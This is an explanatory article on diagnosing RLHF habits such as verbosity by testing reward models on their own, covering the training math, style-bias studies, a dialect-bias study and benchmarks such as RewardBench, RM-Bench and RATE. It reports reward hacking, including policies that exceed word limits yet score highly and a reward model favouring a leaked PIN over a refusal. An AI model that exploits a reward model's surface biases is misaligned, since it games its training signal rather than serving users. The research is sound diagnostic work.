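# Testing reward models on their own to find where RLHF goes wrong

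## How does RLHF work, and where could a habit such as verbosity enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect people's comparisons between answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat assistants. Models trained this way sometimes pick up habits that no developer asked for. Testing the reward model by itself helps developers find out where a habit came from.

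Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates one such habit with two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from Tülu 3 70B, an open model, at successive points in its training. The earlier version answered in four paragraphs of plain prose. The later version, after a round of training on preferences, wrote a numbered list of five items with bold labels, a bulleted list of four applications, and a numbered list of four challenges, with some prose around them. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar. Developers often complain about this kind of formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on formatting habits in model prose, describes online forums where they report bullet points in reply to casual questions and bold headings that nobody requested.

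### The stages of training

A language model that has only been pretrained just continues text. Lambert gives the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, stops after two sentences. So the later stages can shorten answers as well as lengthen them.

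The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict good answers to prompts, word by word. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them from other language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

Next the developers collect preference data. They sample two or more answers to a prompt, and a person or an AI judge marks the better one. They usually keep the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the judge's reason.

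From these comparisons they train the reward model. They usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so a score means nothing until there is another answer to set beside it. Training then minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

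loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. The formula has no term for accuracy or clarity, so a reward model can lower its loss by using any property of the text that helps predict the label, whatever the judge's reasons were. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons and a reward model could detect only which answer was longer. It would minimize its loss by giving the longer answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A real reward model reads the whole text, but it can still give points for length if length helps predict the label.

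The last stage trains the policy, the model that users will talk to. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and developers keep a second, frozen copy as the reference policy. They then look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference policy. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, about 2.3, which gives a penalty of 0.23 points when β is 0.1. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to increase reward.

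Developers have several ways to pursue this aim:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, makes their tokens (word pieces) more probable where the reward beat a learned forecast, and limits how far each update can go.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the learned forecast and compares each answer with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.
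- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference data, raising the chosen answer's probability against the rejected one's, with the reference policy as the baseline.
- Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: it draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### Four suspects

Verbosity could enter through the preference data, the reward model, the alignment objective (the reward-minus-drift formula and the algorithm that maximises it), or the model RLHF started from.

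Verbosity can enter through the preference data. Judges who skim may choose the longer of two equally good answers because it looks like more work. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly will then reward length, even though every step after the labelling has worked correctly. Replacing people with an AI judge does not remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward signal then inherits the judge's own blind spots and linguistic biases. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, put the bias towards longer responses at 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for AI judges.

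The reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is right. A longer answer may win a comparison because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, but the label records only which answer won. Length is also much easier for the model to detect than completeness. If the model learns to use length as a proxy for completeness, it will score a padded answer as highly as a thorough one.

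Maximising the alignment objective can turn a small error in the reward model into a visible habit. A reward model might give longer answers a bonus so slight that it seldom changes which of two ordinary answers scores higher. But the policy trains against that bonus over many updates, and adding words is easier than reasoning better. Wang and colleagues describe this as optimisation amplifying surface features. When β is small, the policy that maximises the objective can greatly enlarge such a bias.

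Verbosity can also come from the starting model, which will be wordy before any preference training begins if its fine-tuning examples came from a wordy model. The penalty for drifting from the reference policy then discourages brevity, because it applies to movement in any direction. A reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes length would leave the habit in place. The starting model can also shape the preference data. Tülu 3's developers sampled answers for comparison from their own model, which is common practice, and if both answers in a pair are long and bulleted, the judge cannot choose a short one.

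Comparing the two Tülu answers narrows down where the lists and the length came from. The fine-tuned model wrote prose, so the lists appeared during preference training. That training used a length-controlled version of DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the lists could come from either the preference data or the objective. Some of the length predates preference training, because the fine-tuned model had already written four paragraphs in answer to a one-line question. One prompt is only an illustration, and in a pipeline with a separate reward model, the same comparison would leave that model as a third possible source.

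### When the long answer is the better one

Length is not a fault in itself. Lambert also gives two answers to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other uses headings and lists, separates steps for tonight from daily habits, and suggests seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Many people would want the second. Lambert argues that critics who dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer" missed how much style matters to a reader taking in information.

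A usable definition of length bias has to mention quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests AI judges for a range of biases, defines it as a tendency to favour longer responses "despite comparable or lower task-related quality". By that definition, a reward model is at fault if it raises a score for words that add nothing, but not if it does so for a forty-word explanation of a step that the shorter answer left out. This distinction is hard to apply to preference votes, because the longer answer is often also the more complete one.

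Arena is a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for one. In a July 2026 post, it similarly says that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, and that the deeper worry is stylish answers that hide errors. Arena checked more than two million factual claims from its users' conversations. In ordinary text chats, about 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If that rate held for longer answers, one with ten claims would contain more than one false claim on average, while looking more thorough to the voter.

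### Do length and formatting still sway judgements?

They do, though how much depends on the task and on the people judging. The standard way to measure the effect dates from August 2024, when Arena was called Chatbot Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, took the Bradley-Terry formula that the site used to rank models and added terms for style:

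P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · d)

Here s is each model's strength, d holds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and γ is the weight of each difference in the votes. Length was the dominant style factor. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The effect persists with newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth once the ranking controlled for length. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people interpret the delay as careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern.

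The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a site similar to Arena run by the French government. After accounting for length, formatting and vocabulary together, it found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8% higher odds. These effects are modest, since 11% higher odds turns an even contest into roughly 53 to 47, but they matter more over thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, with gpt-oss-120b falling 48 and GPT-5.3 rising 43. Bulleted and numbered lists, the most familiar complaint, had no significant effect once the other features were accounted for.

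In the French data, extra length went with 45% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. Voters rewarding completeness would produce roughly this pattern, since a short answer has more left to add, but so would a crude liking for length that wears off. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the effect of formatting from the ranking, its agreement with each of seven capability tests fell slightly, by margins that could be chance. If formatting were pure bias, removing its effect should have improved the agreement. They conclude that votes alone cannot separate bias from quality, and that separating them would take an experiment that changes the presentation while holding the content fixed.

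The conditions of judging also affect how much style and length sway people. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected judgments of web-search answers differently from judgments of ordinary chat. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the plain formula for its search ranking while it studied the difference. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skill through role-play, annotators worked from detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. The benchmark's developers credit that design for the result. But the answers were short and the median gap between them was three tokens, so annotators had little extra length to reward.

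## Why examine the reward model before the trained model?

Suppose a trained policy writes 400 words where 150 would do. The preference data, the reward model, the objective or the starting model could each be responsible. Reading more of the policy's answers will show a developer how bad the problem is, but not which of the four caused it.

The mathematics of the objective makes the difficulty exact. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out a standard result: the policy that maximises reward minus the drift penalty takes the reference policy's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For a long and a short answer to the same prompt, it follows that

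log [π(long) / π(short)] = log [π_ref(long) / π_ref(short)] + [r(long) − r(short)] / β

Users see only the effects of the left-hand side. If the policy is nine times as likely to write the long answer as the short one, the left-hand side is about 2.2. The starting model may already have had those odds, with equal rewards for both answers. Or the starting model may have been equally likely to write either answer, and the long one may have received 0.22 points more reward, with β at 0.1. With β at 0.01, a difference of 0.022 points would produce the same odds.

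A developer who knows β and has kept the reference policy could solve for the reward gap between two answers. But real training only approximates the optimum, so the result would also include the training algorithm's errors. Scoring the two answers with the reward model measures the gap directly. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the scores add. It describes policies that exceeded a word limit in the prompt and still earned high rewards from large general reward models. The scores suggest that the reward models did little to discourage this, which the answers alone would not have shown.

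### Dividing the search

In a pipeline with a separate reward model, the labels affect the final stage of training only through that model's scores. If the reward model scores a padded answer above the tighter original, the developer can examine the labels and how the reward model learned from them. If it scores the two alike, the developer can examine the objective and the starting model instead. Without this test, a developer might pay for thousands of new labels when the problem was the choice of β.

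Researchers called for this kind of tracing fairly early. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) asked for clear attribution of the role that preference data play in the optimisation. *RewardBench* (2024) then supplied a public benchmark for testing reward models, made up of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected answer. It presented such tests partly as a way to learn which values the models embed.

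There are also practical reasons to start with the reward model. A policy can give a different answer each time, so the tester has to choose a sampling temperature and take many samples to measure its habits. It may also refuse a sensitive question or reply in a form that the tester can't use. A reward model returns a number for any text the tester supplies. Testing it directly also avoids training a policy. This matters when comparing many reward models, because each would otherwise need its own training run, with its own β and random variation.

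Christian and colleagues ask a reward model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. This finds the highest-scoring one-token answer for certain, without sampling. But few questions have one-word answers, and a test like this can't detect a preference for long answers.

The wording of the prompt could still affect the scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) argues that reward models let researchers avoid much of the prompt sensitivity that affects studies of language models. The evidence is encouraging but limited to one survey question. Elle varied the question's format, producing 265 combinations of format, model and context, and found no significant difference in how the answers ranked.

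### What each pattern of findings suggests

A developer can learn more by measuring the same feature in the labels, the reward model and the policy. In the table, "lean" means favouring the longer of two equally good answers.

| Finding | Likely source | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and reward model lean equally | The preference data | The reward model's lean came from its own starting model and matches the labels by coincidence. The test failed to hold quality equal, and the longer answers were better. |
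| Labels neutral, reward model leans | The training of the reward model | The lean was a habit of the language model underneath. The check on the labels missed a bias confined to certain prompts. |
| Reward model neutral, policy leans | The objective or its algorithm | The policy's starting model was already wordy. The test missed a bias that appears only on answers like the policy's own. |
| All three lean, the policy far more | The objective, enlarging a bias from the data | The starting model's wordiness accounts for the excess. The test understated the reward model's lean. |

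Labels and reward models may share a bias about formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. A reward model trained on the preferences of such judges would probably favour lists too. But biases in the same direction are weaker evidence that a reward model matches its labels than biases of the same size would be, because a reward model can learn a mild preference and exaggerate it.

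When the labels look neutral but the reward model is biased, the model it was built from is worth checking first. Christian and colleagues studied two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Identical labels can't explain that difference, and Christian and colleagues found the same split in the Gemma and Llama language models before any reward training. A developer can look for this kind of inheritance by scoring the same texts with the reward model before and after it is trained on the preference data, as *SEAL* (2024) does.

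If the reward model doesn't favor longer responses but the trained model still produces them, the easiest next step is to sample from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. Some of the extra length may already be there, as it was with Tülu 3.

A policy can have a much stronger preference than its reward model even when the algorithm is working correctly. If the longer answer won 60% of the comparisons, a reward model would learn to score it 0.41 points higher. With β at 0.1, the formula above would then multiply the starting model's odds of writing the longer answer by about 58. The useful comparison is therefore between the policy's preference and the one the formula predicts. A policy well beyond the prediction suggests a problem with the algorithm, or a reward gap that the test underestimated.

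### Seventeen reward models and African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether reward models judge answers in African American Language as accurately as answers in what they call White Mainstream English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They chose 17 models that had done well on RewardBench, ranging from 1.7 to 19.3 billion parameters. After removing items that contained code, they had 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

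Mire and colleagues translated all of this text with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules in earlier work. Each reward model then judged the same pairs in both versions, and a judgement counted as correct if the chosen answer scored higher.

All 17 models did worse on the translated text. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 7 percentage points, with an average of about 4, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. Some errors were serious. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to "1234".

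Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions of each answer. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with moderate to large standardised effects (0.44 to 1.03). This held even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training a policy against these scores would reward it for answering in mainstream English whichever variety the user wrote in.

The preference for mainstream English was much less clear on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly from Twitter. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. The rule-based translations may explain part of the difference. Speakers had rated the pronunciation rules at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and a reward model might give lower scores to odd spellings in any dialect. The human-written texts are also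 an imperfect comparison, because they came without prompts and don't much resemble a chatbot's answers. A control with equally odd spelling but no dialect features would help separate the effect of dialect from that of spelling.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because reward models see too little African American Language in training. They ran a dialect classifier over the public training data, which they could find for 13 of the models. The data's average scores for African American Language were 0.05 to 0.08, against 0.39 for the human-written examples. They call scarcity a plausible partial cause, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. Two models whose training data both scored 0.07 lost 2 and 7 points of accuracy.

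The study also doesn't show whether annotators marked down African American Language when they saw it. Mire and colleagues kept the original labels for the translated pairs, assuming that people's choices would stay the same, so their result shows an error in the reward models but doesn't establish that the labels were neutral. Retraining one of the reward models with more text in the dialect would test the scarcity explanation. Training a policy against one of them would show whether the incentive towards mainstream English affects the policy as expected.

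### Seven reward models and public opinion

Elle's study concerns questions that have no correct answer. It uses seven open reward models from five developers and two sources of human opinion, OpinionQA and PRISM. OpinionQA has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, with responses from 60 demographic groups. PRISM has 27,172 conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback to language models.

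Elle has the reward model score every possible answer to each question. A softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, like poll results. Elle then compares these shares with the real responses on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The match with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of the two Pythia models. The choice of reward model affected this figure more than the choice of demographic group did. But when groups were ranked by how well they matched each model, the order was largely similar across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for US citizenship. The models best matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did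 little to bring the scores closer to that group's views.

Agreement among models from five developers hints at a common cause. The models may have been trained on overlapping preference data, or built from language models trained on similar text. Elle's design can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes neither the labels nor the starting models.

The measure could also produce some of the agreement. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the softmax turns them into a nearly even split, which will look most like a group whose members disagree with one another. Elle's results are compatible with this, as groups with more extreme political views tended to match poorly. Running the same comparison with a dummy model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the ranking comes from the method.

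Elle trained no policies, and argues that only rankings matter for training, so any two reward models with the same rankings would lead to the same outcome. This is true of best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the top-scoring answer, but not of the objective with a KL penalty, which also depends on the size of the differences in reward. Doubling every difference has the same effect as halving β.

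### Can the stages be separated?

Dividing the search by stage works best when each stage is finished before its result is used in the next. But *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes mismatches that arise from the interaction of reward-model training, policy training and evaluation. Developers may also repeat the stages several times. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that training the reward model is a recurring step in online and iterative RLHF.

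Repeated rounds of RLHF make it harder to tell where a fault began. Suppose the first round produces a wordy policy, and annotators in the second round compare answers from it. They may have no preference for length, but they never see a short answer, so neutral labels from that round would be little help in finding where the wordiness began. A developer can find out when the bias toward length first appeared by keeping the labels and the reward model from every round and running the same test on all of them.

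Testing a reward model is more worthwhile when several projects use it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that one reward model may serve many tasks. Some of these tasks involve no policy training. For example, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses open reward models to flag answers that score below a threshold.

Results from separate tests can also be combined. FsfairX and OffsetBias are two reward models built from Llama 3 8B. OffsetBias's developers built it to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including one towards length. Reber and colleagues found that it improved on length less than first appears, and saw signs that it might now penalise complexity. In the dialect test by Mire and colleagues, OffsetBias lost 5 points of accuracy and FsfairX lost 2, though the FsfairX drop was not statistically significant.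 Someone choosing between the two can use both findings without training anything. Reber and colleagues leave open how far either sensitivity would carry over into a policy.

These benefits depend on access to the reward model. The Interconnects newsletter article *Why reward models are key for alignment* complained that few reward models were public and none came from the top laboratories. Outsiders can test the open models thoroughly and still not know whether a commercial assistant's reward model has the same faults.

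### What to do about DPO

DPO offers no separate reward model to isolate, but the trained policy does define a score for any answer:

implicit reward = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

RewardBench uses this score to put DPO models on the same leaderboard as ordinary reward models. Five of the 17 models in the dialect study were DPO models, and accuracy fell significantly for three of them. Such a test can reveal a bias, but it can't show whether the bias came from the data or the objective, because the score comes from the finished policy, which both have already shaped.

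Interconnects suggests getting around this by training an ordinary reward model on the same preference data and studying that instead. This should help a developer understand the data, but it is more doubtful that the model is a good stand-in for the policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit ones were less accurate when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The researchers trace the weakness to implicit models relying more heavily on the particular tokens in an answer. A stand-in could therefore pass a test of surface wording that the DPO policy would fail. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward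 Model* (2024) also found that implicit reward models consistently did worse than explicit ones.

Testing only the reward model can also make the policy look far more harmful than it is. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares reward models with language models trained from the same Llama and Qwen models on the same 1,000 pairs. On 799 new pairs of answers to requests for advice, none of the language models came close to the reward models' preference for harmful answers.

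Even a DPO model's own scores may be a poor guide to what it writes. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, it scored the valid route above the invalid one 99.3% of the time. When they had the same model write routes, none were valid.

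## How is a reward model tested on its own?

Testing a reward model mostly means choosing answers for it to score. A tester can collect pairs in which one answer is clearly better, alter one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes, or search for answers whose scores are badly wrong.

### Accuracy on pairs of answers

Most published tests measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right.

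Before 2024, developers usually tested reward models on pairs of answers from the test portions of older preference datasets. Annotators disagree about such pairs so often that a reward model's accuracy reaches at most 60% to 70%. *RewardBench* mainly uses pairs where someone can check why one answer is better, for instance because the other contains a bug or a factual error. Its 2,985 pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

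A developer can learn more from the results for each section than from the overall score. FsfairX got 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs right but only 65.1% of the harder ones. In many of the ordinary pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a far weaker one wrote the rejected answer, so a reward model could tell them apart in many ways. The harder section includes pairs whose answers are similar in style, but one addresses a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.

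The safety section can reveal a bias towards answering or refusing. UltraRM-13B correctly favoured a helpful answer for 94.8% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded alarming, but correctly favoured a refusal for only 18% of the dangerous ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite bias, scoring 41.6% on the harmless prompts and 93% on the dangerous ones. Averaging each model's two scores would hide these biases and make both models look mediocre on safety.

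Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), than on the original. But researchers still use the original, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) did in November.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

If the better answer were also the longer one in 90% of the pairs, a reward model that only counted words would score 90%. One way to check for this is to score the pairs in which the chosen answer is longer separately from the rest, as Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did with RewardBench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. FsfairX got 95.1% of the first group right and 77.9% of the second, compared with 86.7% overall. But the groups contain different prompts. Refusals are usually short, so the second group probably includes many safety questions,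 and it may simply be harder.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same prompts throughout. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, right and wrong, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. For chat questions, Liu, Yao and colleagues inserted factual errors into correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then produced two plainer versions of every answer, first by removing the Markdown formatting and then by summarising what was left.

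Each of the 1,327 prompts has a correct answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Normal comparisons, the two answers have the same style. In the Easy ones, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the Hard ones, the wrong answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that responds to content should do well on all three types, while one that relies on length or Markdown should do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

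In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
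| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but when the wrong answer has the richer style, BTRM does far worse and SOLAR does somewhat better. A developer worried about verbosity would want to know about this difference, which the average doesn't show.

Sorting test pairs by length can easily miss a bias. Shinoda and colleagues tested a small reward model, GRM-Gemma2-2B. Its accuracy on RewardBench was nearly the same whether the chosen answer was longer (89.9%) or not (89.3%), but on RM-Bench its accuracy fell from 86.7% on Easy to 45.7% on Hard.

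A low Hard score can mean that a reward model overvalues style, or that it rewards completeness and fails to detect the error in the longer answer. The short, correct answers to chat questions average 40 tokens, against more than 350 for the detailed versions, so they leave out a good deal of useful material. The Normal score helps distinguish the two explanations because it measures how often the reward model detects the error when style is equal. BTRM misses about 30% of these errors, so style can't explain all its failures on Hard.

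Some AI judges write out their reasons, which makes the limits of accuracy easier to see. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons that 19 language models gave with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini reached similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less. In one case the user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both models picked the answer that people had picked. o3 counted the characters, while o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading that claimed the advertisements were short enough. An ordinary reward model gives only a number, so a tester has to infer its reasons from how the number changes. (Even a written reason may not be what produced the verdict.)

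### Correlation between reward and length

A tester can also sample many answers to each prompt and measure how strongly reward correlates with length. The correlation must be computed among answers to the same prompt. This test uses the kind of answers a policy writes, and it requires no judgement about which answer is better.

Suppose a factual question gets answers of 20, 40 and 60 words, with rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. A request for an essay gets answers of 300, 400 and 500 words, with rewards of 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. Within each prompt, the reward falls steadily as the answer gets longer, so the correlation between length and reward is −1. Across all six answers, the correlation is about +0.93, because the essay prompt has both longer answers and higher rewards.

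The reward gap between the two prompts is meaningless because Bradley-Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt. To remove differences between prompts, the tester can calculate the correlation within each prompt and average the results, or subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before combining the answers.

A positive correlation between length and reward doesn't show whether a reward model favors padding or thoroughness, since either could produce it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between length and reward on preference pairs for its baseline reward model, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Finding out which one the model favors requires changing length in a controlled way.

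### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Because the prompt and the content are the same, any difference in score should come from that feature.

Deleting a feature from a response gives the cleanest pairs. A short script can strip the asterisks from bold text, or the exclamation mark from "Sure!", without changing any words. This works only for surface features. Deleting the bullet markers from a list leaves a column of fragments, which the reward model might score lower because they read badly. And no script can make an answer less verbose.

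For those features, testers have a language model rewrite the answer, with an instruction such as "add bullet points and change nothing else". Rewriting can add a feature as well as remove it, but the language model usually makes other changes too. It fixes typos, smooths awkward phrases and shifts the text towards its own style. The reward model's score may then change because of these edits, and the tester will attribute the change to the bullet points.

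Reber and colleagues designed RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to cancel out these unwanted edits. The quantity they want is the average of

r(x, answer with the feature) − r(x, answer without it)

where everything else about the answer stays the same. RATE rewrites each answer twice. If the original has bullets, the first rewrite removes them and the second puts them back. The tester then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the language model, so both should have its corrections, and subtracting one score from the other should leave only the effect of the bullets. For an original without bullets, the order is reversed.

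To check the method, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. FsfairX gave −7.6 to a misspelled review beginning "It wsa great". GPT-4o's first rewrite began "Great to see", had no typos, and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite, also without typos, began "It was great" and scored −5.6 too. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct difference of zero. As the researchers misspelled more words, the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing plain averages got worse, while RATE's stayed near zero.

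RATE is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice each cost about $60. Its guarantee assumes that the rewriter's unwanted edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. Fixing typos meets the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it every time. The assumption is harder to meet when the feature is length, because a language model that lengthens an answer may add a useful example, and one that shortens it may cut the example out again. RATE would then count the value of the example as an effect of length.

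Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than by comparing averages, and suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. FsfairX's result on RM-Bench, which seems to conflict with this, is good evidence that the model responds to presentation but weaker evidence that it rewards length as such. It scored 86.5% on the Easy comparisons and 43.3% on the Hard ones, but those comparisons vary Markdown as well as length. They also compare original text with text that GPT-4o has rewritten once or twice, a mismatch that RATE avoids. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a test closer to RATE, in which a language model rewrites an answer and then shortens its own rewrite, and the reward model scores both.

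### Skew and miscalibration

With a set of counterfactual pairs, a tester can ask how often the reward model favours the feature and whether people agree. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a measure for each. Let Δᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, for pair i of N. Then

skew rate = (number of pairs with Δᵢ > 0) / N

miscalibration rate = (number of pairs where the reward model and the majority of people choose different versions) / N

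Human skew is the share of pairs in which most people choose the version with more of the feature. An ideal reward model would have a miscalibration rate of zero, so its skew would match the human skew. That skew need not be 50%, because people may have good reason to prefer bullet points in some answers.

A test might use ten answers, each in a bulleted and a plain version. The reward model might score the bulleted version higher in eight pairs, while most people prefer it in six.

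| | People prefer bullets | People prefer plain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers bullets | 5 | 3 |
| Reward model prefers plain | 1 | 1 |

The reward model's skew is 80% and the human skew is 60%. They disagree on four of the ten pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 40%. The skews differ by only 20 points because one of the errors goes the other way and offsets part of the bias. With the same two skews, the disagreement could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%. A reward model could even match the human skew of 60% and still disagree with people on eight of the ten pairs. It would have no overall bias towards lists, but it would often prefer them where people don't and reject them where people do.

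Ten pairs are enough to explain the arithmetic but far too few for a real test. An 80% skew on ten pairs is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 94%. The same skew on 500 pairs would have a margin of about 3.5 points either way.

Neither rate accounts for the size of the difference. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3, although the policy's odds depend on the lead divided by β. A tester who wants to predict the effect of training should report the average Δ alongside the skew.

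### Benchmarks of superficial features in 2026

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, covers 12 biases, of which nine apply to reward models that score one answer at a time. They include length, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery and citations of authority. For most of these, a language model edits both answers in a pair that people have already judged, removing the feature from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A second language model rechecks each pair, and the benchmark keeps only those in which the better answer is still better. For length, it kept 291 of 500 pairs.

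The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is

(pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the edit)

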